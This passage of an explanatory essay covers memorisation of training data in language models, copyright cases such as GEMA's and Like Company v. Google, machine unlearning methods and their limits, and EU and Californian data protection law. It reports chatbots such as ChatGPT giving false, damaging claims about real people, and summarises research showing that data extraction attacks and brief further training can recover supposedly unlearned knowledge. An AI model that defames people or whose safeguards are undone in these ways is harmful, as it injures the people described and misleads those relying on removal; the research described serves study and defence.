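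Smit is right to reject the second step, but a better reason is that nobody can duplicate, sell or play back a memory without the person's help. Smit's reason, that human memory is fallible, is weaker because people who know a long poem perfectly are no more liable than people who misremember parts of it. If someone writes the poem down, the paper is a copy, even though the memory was not. Weights are like the paper because they are a file, which is an object, whereas a brain is part of a person. Smit makes a version of this point about Dutch law, under which fixing a work on any object that serves to make it visible or audible is a reproduction.

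The other half of Guadamuz's argument is that the law protects authors against reproduction, not memorisation. That is true, but it doesn't help decide the case, because the dispute is over whether memorisation in a model is a form of reproduction. Choosing a different word can't settle that for either side. A lawyer who says "stored" instead of "memorised" still has to show that the model stores the works.

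Guadamuz makes a stronger argument about evidence in *Persistence of memorization*, a post on his blog TechnoLlama. He writes that rights holders have mostly failed to get training itself declared unlawful, so they now claim that the trained model is an infringing copy and rely on a few striking examples. Memorisation is rare. Researchers often need "attacks" to reveal it, and it mainly affects items that the training data repeats many times, such as viral images and famous poems. Developers can reduce it by removing the duplicates. That memorisation can happen doesn't prove that it happened to the work in question, and Guadamuz accuses the Munich court of treating the possibility as proof.

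This is sound as a warning against general claims. An author who has no evidence about her own book shouldn't win just because Llama 3.1 70B memorised *Harry Potter*. But rarity is no defence against someone whose work the model does reproduce. GEMA represents well-known songwriters, and famous lyrics that many websites repeat are the kind of text that Guadamuz would expect a model to memorise. Ordinary requests were enough to produce the lyrics, so GEMA didn't need attacks. Smit adds that a small percentage of a huge body of training data can still be an enormous number of works.

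Despite the poem argument, Guadamuz concedes on TechnoLlama that a claimant has a case on proof that a model is "capable of reproducing specific inputs". That is close to the test the Munich judges applied to the nine songs, so his main disagreement with them is about whether the weights infringe or only the output does. If only the output infringes, OpenAI could solve the problem with a filter that blocks lyrics, but a filter wouldn't be enough if the weights infringe too.

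(Google has funded some of Guadamuz's academic work: Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, list the company as funder of their study of a case in which it is the defendant. The arguments on the blog stand or fall on their own.)

### Copies that appear only some of the time

A piano roll plays the same tune every time, but a chatbot may output a song in one conversation and something else in the next. Lemley and Cooper point out that copyright law has never had to decide whether information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. They find the US statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful on this question, and more than a hundred pending US lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright.

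They predict that US courts will take a functional view and find that a model contains a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. This test is narrower than the definition of memorisation that Cooper wrote with Grimmelmann, which counts any method of reconstruction. Cooper and Grimmelmann concluded that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in the copyright sense. On the narrower test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain *Harry Potter*, which it reproduces from a few opening letters. It would presumably not contain a passage that it would output once in a quadrillion tries, even if a statistical comparison proves that training left a trace of that passage.

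Between those extremes, someone has to say what "straightforward" means, and the answer depends on who is trying. Suppose that a chatbot outputs a certain song once in 10,000 requests for it. A songwriter's lawyer who asks a thousand times has only about a 10 percent chance of ever seeing the song:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

But if the public makes a million such requests, the chatbot will output the song about a hundred times. The lawyer would say the song is hard to extract, but the company would still have distributed it to about a hundred people.

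The test also depends on the state of research. If someone finds a better way of prompting, a work that was hard to extract may become easy to extract, and the same weights would become a copy without having changed. Developers can't easily plan for that. Lemley and Cooper call the outcome they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but they still think it is the most likely reading of current law.

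### The first case before the EU's highest court

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can give a final answer for the EU. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) expected a case before the Court to settle whether developers may train on protected works at all. Smit thought the same case especially relevant to copies inside a model, but the Court may not settle either question.

The case is *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one about Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that this site published an article about a singer who dreamed of bringing dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. An unknown user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary. Gemini's answer described critics' concerns and a special pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, none of which was in the article. The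 answer also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, but a pool of that size would hold 1,875. Like Company sued under a separate EU right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications, not under copyright in the article.

A Hungarian court asked the CJEU four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges independently, gave a non-binding opinion. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommends that the Court reject the training questions as inadmissible. He considers them hypothetical because nothing shows that Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini, and training isn't an "online use" of a publication anyway.

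Szpunar still answers them in case the judges disagree. The text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. But Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, cautions that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases.

The opinion discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from training and the stages before it. The Court left that discussion out of its press release, and the general statement about training doesn't settle the status of the trained model. A developer may be entitled to copy a song to train a model but not to keep the song in the weights, as the Munich court decided. The judges only began deliberating in November 2026, and if they follow Szpunar's advice on admissibility, they won't rule on the trained model in this case.

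The questions Szpunar wants the Court to answer are about a different part of the technology, Gemini's ability to search the web while answering and add what it finds to the prompt. An article that reaches the user this way need not be in the weights, so the case is about the system around the model. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, asked the Court to keep this distinction in view, noting that the data a chatbot retrieves generally plays no part in the learning process. It warned that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could deprive society of some of the benefits of AI. The Court's press office also chose its words carefully, putting "understand" and "trained" in quotation marks when it described language models.

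Under Szpunar's test, a chatbot's answer can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may still use the facts. Rijo adds that Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to this use, as well as the idea that a paraphrase is always safe. The dolphin summary, however, probably doesn't meet the test for infringement.

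A judge can apply this test by comparing the answer with the article, without a theory of what a model remembers. Szpunar's rule on responsibility is just as practical. The company that provides the chatbot is responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. The Munich judges reached a similar result by asking who had trained and run the model. Szpunar's rule gives a company more room to defend itself, because one that has taken proper precautions may not be responsible for an answer that gets past them.

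## Forgetting: what unlearning methods remove

A Munich court found copies of lyrics in OpenAI's weights. A developer that loses a case like this has to change the weights or stop using the model. People who want their personal data out of a model often ask for much the same thing. Researchers call changing the weights in this way "unlearning", and people commonly say the model has forgotten the material.

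### Four things called forgetting

Nobody chooses which phone number a person forgets, and the loss is seldom complete. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it easily in a list. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he relearned lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he could no longer recite them, so some trace of them had remained in his memory.

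Deleting a file is deliberate and precise. The file has a name and a place on the disk, and deleting it leaves the other files alone. (Many operating systems at first only mark the space as free, so recovery software can bring the file back until something overwrites it.)

Catastrophic forgetting is an unintended effect of training, in which new training overwrites what earlier training achieved. It happens even in the toy model with one weight. After training on "The cat sat on the mat", the model's weight was −0.354 and it gave "mat" a probability of 0.33. If the program then trains it 20 times on the sentence about the rocket landing on the moon, the weight falls to −1.02 and the probability of "mat" falls to 0.11, which is lower than before it was trained on the cat sentence. The program reduces the error on the current passage and does nothing to protect earlier ones.

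Machine unlearning means deliberately changing a trained model so that it resembles one that never saw certain training data, called the forget set. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) suggest a spectrum between such targeted change and catastrophic forgetting. People who ask a company to make a model forget something probably expect the equivalent of deleting a file. In experiments, the result has usually been closer to Ebbinghaus's forgetting of memorized syllables, which he could relearn faster than he had first learned them.

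### Matching the retrained model

*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits the computer scientists Cao and Yang with introducing machine unlearning. Their method suits programs that learn only from a few sums computed from the data. Suppose a program predicts exam marks by storing the total of ten marks, 700, and dividing by ten. If a student with a mark of 60 wants to be removed, the program subtracts 60 and divides 640 by nine. The new average, 71.1, is exactly what it would have been if the student had never taken the exam.

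Nobody can subtract a book from a language model in this way. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so leaving out one page would have changed every later step. The sure method is to train again from scratch without the forget set, and the retrained model is the standard for judging all other methods.

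Bourtoule and colleagues call an unlearning method exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data. They compare probabilities because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the finished weights, because models with the same weights may have been trained on different data. The evidence has to come from the procedure the developer followed.

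Approximate unlearning means coming close to the retrained model. One common definition requires that for every set *S* of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in *S*) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5 percent. If both are 0, the unlearning is exact.

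### Retraining one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues found a cheaper way to get an exact result, provided that the developer prepares for it before training:

1. Divide the training data into parts called shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Feed it the shard in slices, and save a copy of the weights before each new slice.
3. In use, let all the models answer and take a majority vote.
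4. When someone asks for an item's removal, find its shard, load the weights saved just before its slice, and train that one model again from there without the item.

The other models never saw the item, so they don't need to change. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as with full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had seen too little data for a difficult task. Starting with models already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

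A language model needs far more data than an image classifier, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this approach as too resource-intensive at that scale. Bogen and colleagues add that developers can't apply it to a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Llama 3. Exact deletion may still be possible for language models, since *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) is about doing it in models with billions of weights.

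### Running the training step backwards

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the existing weights and adjust them. The simplest is gradient ascent, in which the program reverses the ordinary training step and moves each weight in the direction that raises the error. Suppose the toy model has trained on the cat sentence and then the rocket sentence, and its developer wants the cat sentence out:

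| Toy model | Weight | Probability of "mat" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both sentences | −0.395 | 0.31 |
| Retrained on the rocket sentence only | −0.538 | 0.25 |
| After one reversed step on the cat sentence | −0.533 | 0.26 |
| After two reversed steps | −0.681 | 0.20 |
| After ten reversed steps | −2.138 | 0.01 |

One reversed step brings the model very close to one retrained without the sentence, but further steps move it away again. After ten steps, the model gives "mat" a probability near zero, while the retrained model would still give it a probability of one in four. A developer who doesn't have the retrained model can't tell from the reversed steps when to stop, and hoped to avoid the expense of training one.

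In a model with billions of weights, the reversed steps also damage everything else that depends on the same weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the general form of the usual remedy, which is to balance several aims in one quantity. With gradient ascent, the program makes this as small as it can:

−(error on the forget set) + α × (error on retained data) + γ × (distance from the original weights)

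The first term rewards a large error on the forget set, the second preserves performance on other data, and the third discourages large changes. The developer chooses α and γ. Other methods replace the first term, for example with one that scrambles the numbers the model computes internally when a prompt involves the unwanted subject.

Unlearning can be impossible, even in principle, without the retained data. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study methods that use only the trained model and the forget set. Their simplest example can be restated in exam marks. A program learns the pass mark by storing the lowest mark that passed. It stores 52 both for a class with passing marks of 52, 60 and 71 and for a class with passing marks of 52, 69 and 71. If the student with 52 asks to be removed, the right answer becomes 60 for the first class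 and 69 for the second, but a program that has kept only the number 52 has no way to determine which is correct.

To handle such requests, the program would have had to keep more of the marks from the start. Radić and colleagues prove that for learners of this kind, the information needed grows at least in proportion to the number of items that people may ask to delete. A model that retains little of its training data may therefore be harder to unlearn from, even though a person who remembers less has less to forget.

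### A memoir and its reviews

Suppose a woman publishes a memoir about growing up in a lighthouse, and a developer trains a model on it. She asks the developer to remove the book. The developer deletes the file and trains a new model from scratch, which is as thorough as unlearning can be. But the training data still contains forty reviews of the book, and most of them mention the lighthouse, name her brother and quote the book's opening sentence. When she asks the new model about herself, it outputs all three.

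The unlearning has succeeded by definition, because the developer retrained the model without the memoir file, which therefore had no effect on the new model's weights. But the author sees that the model still quotes her book.

Bogen and colleagues explain such cases by distinguishing removal from suppression, two goals that people often confuse. Removal concerns the effect of particular training data on the weights, while suppression concerns the model's outputs, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

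Removing data from a model's training set can fail to suppress the information it contained, even when the model can no longer quote that data. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data, but with the data of many similar people. If a user includes that person's address and age in a prompt, the model may combine them with what it learned from the others and output the person's health condition. They also cite CommonCanvas, an image model that can produce pictures of Mickey Mouse even though he appeared in its training data only in people's personal photographs, not in unlicensed copyrighted images.

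The memoir's author might ask the developer to remove the reviews too. Somebody then has to decide where to stop, since a local newspaper may have written about the lighthouse long before the book came out. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to discuss the same problem. If a developer removes only the copyrighted pictures, pictures of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes remain, but removing everything to do with comics, spiders and the colours red and blue would go much too far.

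Suppression can leave the memoir in the model's weights. The developer might fine-tune the original model to decline questions about the author, or add a filter to the system. A filter has to recognise the material it blocks, so the system still needs some information about her.

| What the developer does | Effect of the memoir on the weights | What the author sees |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains without the memoir | Gone | The model still draws on the reviews |
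| Retrains without the memoir or the reviews | Gone | Much less about her, and nothing else that the reviews taught the model |
| Fine-tunes the model to decline | Remains | The model usually declines |
| Filters her name out of the answers | Remains | No answer that names her |

The best of these methods for her depends on her complaint. If she objects to strangers reading about her brother, suppression helps her more than retraining. If she objects to the developer keeping a copy of her book, only removal solves the problem. If the developer has published the weights, a filter won't help, because other people can run the model without it.

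### Who gets to use the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained model as the reference. They would call other methods suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal, depending on what each method does.

They object to the loose usage because it distorts the tests. Many papers count unlearning as successful if a model no longer answers questions about the forget set correctly. A model that refuses every question gets the best possible score on that measure, though the retrained model might still answer some of them correctly. The same measure would rank ten reversed steps above one in the toy example, even though one step comes much closer to the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues note that TOFU, a widely used test, includes a comparison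 with a retrained model, but that several later papers use the test without the comparison.

Their best example is about a skill. A developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics in general. If the developer later has to make it unlearn the solutions, the model could pass the usual test by refusing to answer the problems they solve, while keeping the general improvement. To meet the retraining standard, it would have to lose whatever skill it gained from the solutions.

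Yoon and colleagues answer several objections, including that in practice people only care whether the model discloses something. They agree that non-disclosure is often enough, but reply that information a model merely withholds can come back after further training or under a differently worded prompt. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a leading model just for comparison. They suggest using a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or the weights saved before training on the forget set, and saying openly what it can't show. That seems right, since a claim still needs evidence even when the evidence is expensive.

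A harder objection in the memoir case is that the retrained model may be the wrong target. It can still answer from other sources, and it may invent an answer where the missing text would have given it a true one. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but consider them separate from unlearning, which is meant only to remove the forget set's influence. That settles what the word should mean in a research paper, but the memoir's author still needs to be told, before she makes the request, that unlearning may not stop the model from quoting her.

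A milder proposal is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee. It also looks more achievable than their own proposal, because so many different methods are already called unlearning.

### Removed or hidden

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), a paper by two Microsoft researchers, was an early claim to have made a language model forget. It reported that fine-tuning had effectively erased the ability of Meta's Llama 2 7B to generate or recall Harry Potter content. The fine-tuning took about one hour of processor time, compared with more than 184,000 hours to train the model.

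They had considered gradient ascent and found it unpromising. In the sentence "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is'", the next word is "Harry", and any good model can predict that from the sentence itself. Penalising the prediction would mainly damage the model's handling of the words "my name is". So they tried to work out what a model that had never seen the books would predict, and trained towards that:

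1. They had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books, with neutral replacements. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". The list ran to about 1,500 entries.
2. They put the replacements into the text and recorded what the original model predicted at each point.
3. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, to see which tokens became more likely, and marked those tokens down in the recorded predictions.
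4. They fine-tuned the original model on the real text, with the adjusted predictions as the correct answers.

When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. People who have forgotten something can usually say so, but a language model assigns probabilities to the next token whether or not its weights encode the answer. Unless fine-tuning has made "I don't know" a likely output, the model may well make something up.

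Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves (the model still listed Hogwarts among fictional schools) and published the weights so that others could look for more. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a cleverly phrased question could still bring out facts about the books. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that a model's answers can change a great deal while the information behind them remains.

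Testing a model one question at a time can't establish how much information remains after unlearning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts from a stricter definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and the training data had said so. If unlearning removes the date, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two cases.

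Researchers tested whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded, for example, doesn't help anyone date a particular earthquake. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model then gets the remaining dates right, the information must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

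The three methods Deeb and Roger tested all failed on facts from the model's original training. The unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same extra training. For invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had recently taught the model by fine-tuning, however, two of the methods kept recovery below 35 percent, not far from what guessing among four options would give. They had only one such set of facts, but the result suggests that tests which teach a model something new and then unlearn it may make the methods look better than they are.

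The test can prove that information was hidden, but not that it is gone. A method might hide each fact differently, so that recovering some facts wouldn't help recover the others.

Models may recover unlearned knowledge even without further training on the relevant subject. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that models that had apparently lost their knowledge of a field of biology regained it after further training on ordinary web text. The paper concludes that the unlearning methods had taught the models to filter out the knowledge, which was still there. This explanation fits the speed of the recovery, since brief training on general text is unlikely to have taught the models the field from scratch.

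More recent work largely reaches the same conclusion. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that existing methods tend either to leave the information recoverable or to cause catastrophic forgetting. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works and ran experiments on images and text. They call much of the forgetting "shallow", meaning that a model appears to have forgotten the material, but small changes to its weights bring it back. In one experiment with image classifiers, most of the unlearned models behaved very differently from the retrained one when the researchers tried to recover the material. The paper also proves limits on how much small weight changes can recover after certain methods with mathematical guarantees, so better methods may solve the problem.

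Even completely removing information from a model's weights could leave copies elsewhere in the system. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to August 2026, conclude that tests on a model alone can't show that information is gone from search indexes, saved conversations and other stores around the model, or that it won't return after later updates.

### Models that never learned

A model that never saw the material is a useful comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, they first removed documents about areas of biology that could help someone build a weapon. The strict filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, a little over 8 percent of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged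 documents and kept the harmless ones.

The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on a test that didn't let them compare the possible answers, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated subjects. They also applied methods that suppress the same knowledge to a model trained on unfiltered data. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the suppression but restored nothing in the filtered models. Even training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject didn't fully restore the knowledge. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with suppressed knowledge.

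Deeb and Roger wanted to distinguish information that is hidden in a model from information that is absent. A model can recover hidden information after a little training on something else, but it has to be taught information that is absent.

When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it and did well. The suppression methods prevented this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend using both filtering and suppression, though no combination they tried withstood every attack. Their models are small by current standards, and Bogen and colleagues' examples suggest that a larger model might work out more of the missing material from what remains.

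Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help the memoir's author while the current model is in use. But developers train new models regularly, and Bogen and colleagues mention that a developer could collect removal requests and handle them in a single retraining run. Her book could be excluded from the next model's training data. Until then, the developer can offer her suppression, and should describe it to her as suppression rather than removal.

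## Erasure: data protection law and trained models

An author who wants her memoir removed from a model's weights has to rely on copyright law or the developer's goodwill. People who want their personal data removed may have another claim, at least in the European Union. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let them demand that organisations erase data about them. This right is nicknamed the "right to be forgotten", a metaphor taken from human memory.

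### The nickname and the text

Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) uses the phrase "right to be forgotten" only in its heading, in brackets and quotation marks. The text below the heading refers to "erasure". A person can require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, to erase it without undue delay if one of six grounds applies, such as that the controller no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The controller can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty or certain kinds of research. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, AI developers may use such exceptions to refuse requests even if they find a way to erase the data.

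The nickname "right to be forgotten" is broader than the right in Article 17. The article binds one controller at a time, although a controller that has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. In the 2014 case that made the right famous, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that a Spanish man could ask Google to remove links to information about the auction of his repossessed home. The newspaper's own page stayed online, so in unlearning terms the result was suppression.

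Inaccuracy is not one of the six grounds for erasure. Someone who believes their data is false would normally start from Article 16, the right to have inaccurate data corrected, or argue that the controller must erase the data because keeping false data is unlawful.

### A metaphor made for minds

In *Humans Forget, Machines Remember*, Fosch Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li (2018) gave an early account of why the nickname "right to be forgotten" doesn't fit the technology. They argue that the law treats human and machine memory alike. Asking an organisation to delete data is, metaphorically, asking people to forget it, and they think the metaphor suits only human minds. They conclude that AI systems may be unable to fulfil the aims of the right.

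Fosch Villaronga and colleagues use MySQL, a widely used database program, as their technical example. Each record has a pointer to the next, and a search follows the pointers. To delete a record, the program redirects the previous record's pointer so that searches skip the deleted one. As with a deleted file, the data stays on the disk until something overwrites it, and logs and backups may hold further copies. Since the GDPR doesn't define erasure, the researchers ask which of these places a controller has to erase the data from.

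Erasing data from a model's weights is harder than erasing it from a database. An engineer with enough time and access can find every copy of a database record and overwrite it, but a model's weights contain no separate record to find. The 2018 title also oversimplifies both halves of its comparison. Models don't retain most of their training text, and people can't forget on request. In the article's epigraph, Montaigne writes that the wish to forget a thing fixes it in the memory.

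Fosch Villaronga and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers deleted single, randomly chosen items from the training data of several classification programs, and the results hardly changed. Removing one person's data may therefore have little effect on a model's results, even if retraining the model is expensive. They caution that the people who ask for deletion may have something in common, in which case removing their data could distort the results more than random deletions do.

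### Do weights hold personal data?

Article 17 plainly covers personal data in the training files that a developer keeps. Extending it to the finished model takes an argument:

1. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.
2. A model's weights hold information about people in the training data.
3. Somebody could obtain that information by means reasonably likely to be used.
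4. So the weights contain personal data, and people with grounds for erasure can demand it there too.

The GDPR defines personal data. The dispute is about what a model's weights contain and how easily anyone could extract it.

Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, disputes the argument in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It gives the example of the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which a tokenizer splits into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel" and "ogen". The model has learned that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe" ("effort"). HmbBfDI regards this as a fact about German, not about Ms Müller. It contrasts tokens with things the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or to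 something that person owns. It concludes that a language model stores no personal data, so data protection law does not apply to keeping one on a server. The Danish authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

AI companies made the same atomizing argument about copyright, and it has the same weakness here. A police file refers to a person even though none of its individual letters do. A language model's probabilities also depend on the whole passage, not just on "Mü". After "Mia Müller, the dentist from Altona, was born on", the model might give a single date a probability near 1, which would be information about her. Statistical reports can also reveal personal information, since the average salary in a department with one employee is that employee's salary.

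HmbBfDI has a better argument about effort. The CJEU counts only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate time, money and labour. Extraction takes expertise, and researchers need the training data to check whether the output is genuine. One research team put the cost of an attack at 200 dollars, but HmbBfDI objects that this covers only the 25 million queries, not the team's skill or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany.

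All of that applies to deliberate attacks, but someone who simply asks a chatbot for a phone number can check the answer by calling the number. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) gives the example that asking ChatGPT or Copilot who heads the Swiss data protection authority is enough to get his name. The firm treats the prompt as the means of identification, and would ask of each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt.

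### "Absorbed" data

Other authorities disagreed with Hamburg, as datenrecht.ch noted. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, gave a common answer at Ireland's request. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights as mathematical objects. The word suggests a sponge, which doesn't keep each drop in a separate place but can still be squeezed for water. A sponge is a better metaphor for weights than a filing cabinet, although a model, unlike a sponge, doesn't give back everything it took in.

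The European Data Protection Board uses a test for anonymity that doesn't rely on the metaphor. It treats a model as anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about any person in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anybody can download needs stronger evidence of anonymity than one that only a company's employees can reach. A developer that claims anonymity must document it, and passing tests against known attacks doesn't show that the model resists other attacks.

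Of the European positions, this one fits the research on memorisation best, because it allows for differences between models. It is also strict, and a large model trained on the web would probably fail it if the model revealed one private person's phone number in response to ordinary questions. But that wouldn't give everyone else in the training data a right to erasure from the weights, since Article 17 covers only data about the person who asks.

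### California moves from weights to systems

California's legislators addressed the question by listing the forms that personal information can take. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, shows how the wording changed. In June 2024 the list included "the model weights of artificial neural networks", alongside compressed and encrypted files. Industry associations replied that weights are mathematical values containing no personal data, and that companies couldn't carry out deletion requests on them.

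The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to ZIP files. She argued that a business could use a model to compress its customers' data and send it to a buyer, and that the law should treat this like sending a compressed spreadsheet. It should, but the customers' information would be in the compressed file, and the model's ability to compress that information doesn't show that the model contains it. The same objection applies in the copyright debate. Her other argument, that models can reproduce long stretches of their training data, supports the bill better.

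Bauer-Kahan then agreed to replace the reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The revised list, quoted in a memo by the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024), also includes paper documents and vinyl records. Francis, Do and Gray report in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and they think it introduces new ambiguities.

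Under the new wording, nobody has to prove what any particular weight holds. But the wording also shifts the law's focus from the model to the system around it. A chatbot that looks people up on the web can output personal information even if its weights hold none, and a good enough filter might take a system outside the wording without changing the weights. An industry coalition that included CCIA (2024) asked for a veto, calling the new wording inaccurate and misleading and complaining that the bill didn't define "AI systems".

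| | Picture of the model | When the law reaches it | What a person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI | Statistics about language | Never, though it reaches the chatbot's input and output | Access, correction or erasure in the input and output |
| EDPB | Weights that may have absorbed personal data | When somebody could realistically obtain the data | Erasure that may extend to the model, if a ground applies |
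| AB 1008 | One more format for information, like a compressed file | When the system can output personal information | The rights that California's privacy act already gave |

### One false statement

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot about Mia Müller, a nurse, and it answers that she lost her licence for stealing medicines. She has never lost her licence, and she wants the statement removed.

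If the authority follows the Hamburg paper, she can ask the clinic what its system outputs about her and have that corrected or, if there are legal grounds, erased. The clinic can probably comply by using a filter. It doesn't have to change the model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If a second clinic uses the same model, she will have to make a new request there.

She has a better chance of succeeding against the developer under the EDPB's opinion. The chatbot made the statement in answer to an ordinary question, so unless it found the statement on the web, the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody is likely to obtain data about her from the model. The developer can't rely on the statement being false, because the opinion also covers inaccurate data that a model has arrived at statistically. She still needs one of the grounds for erasure in Article 17. The clinic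 should have checked whether the developer trained the model lawfully.

If she lived in California, the chatbot would clearly count as capable of outputting personal information about her. But according to the committee's analysis, the privacy act's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the false claim that she stole medicines did not come from her. The right to correct inaccurate information, which voters added in 2020, fits her complaint better. AB 1008 makes it harder for a company to argue that nothing in its AI system can be personal information, but it doesn't give her a general right to have a falsehood deleted.

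People have made real complaints like hers. In April 2024 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block the answer only by blocking everything about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. The answer also included true details, such as his home town. The group asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model.

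### Four ways to remove it

The remedy that would help Ms Müller depends on where the false statement came from. A web page in the training data may have contained the accusation, against either her or another nurse with the same name. Or there may have been no such page, and the model generated the accusation from patterns in stories about other people.

| Remedy | If a page in the training data accused her | If the model made it up |
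|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks the answer in this system, and perhaps true answers about her and her namesakes | The same |
| Unlearning | May hide the accusation, though further training may bring it back | No forget set contains the accusation, so the developer can only train the model towards another answer |
| Retraining | Removes the page's influence, but other pages may repeat the claim | No accusing page to leave out, and the new model may invent something else |
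| Deleting the model | Ends the answer wherever the developer controls the model | The same |

The nickname fits the invented accusation worst, because a person can only forget something they once knew, and this accusation had no source for the developer to delete. Even if the developer retrained the model without any text that mentions Ms Müller, the model could still complete a sentence about her. For an invented claim, a correction or a filter is likely to help more than even thorough erasure. Fine-tuning the model to say that it has no reliable information about her would also help, if it worked for differently worded questions.

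The EDPB mentions filters and unlearning, but mainly as extra safeguards that a developer can offer to justify using people's data. It doesn't endorse either as a way of fulfilling Article 17. It also observes that measures on a model's output may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. A filter could therefore satisfy the part of the Board's test about queries but not the part about direct extraction.

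### Deleting the whole model

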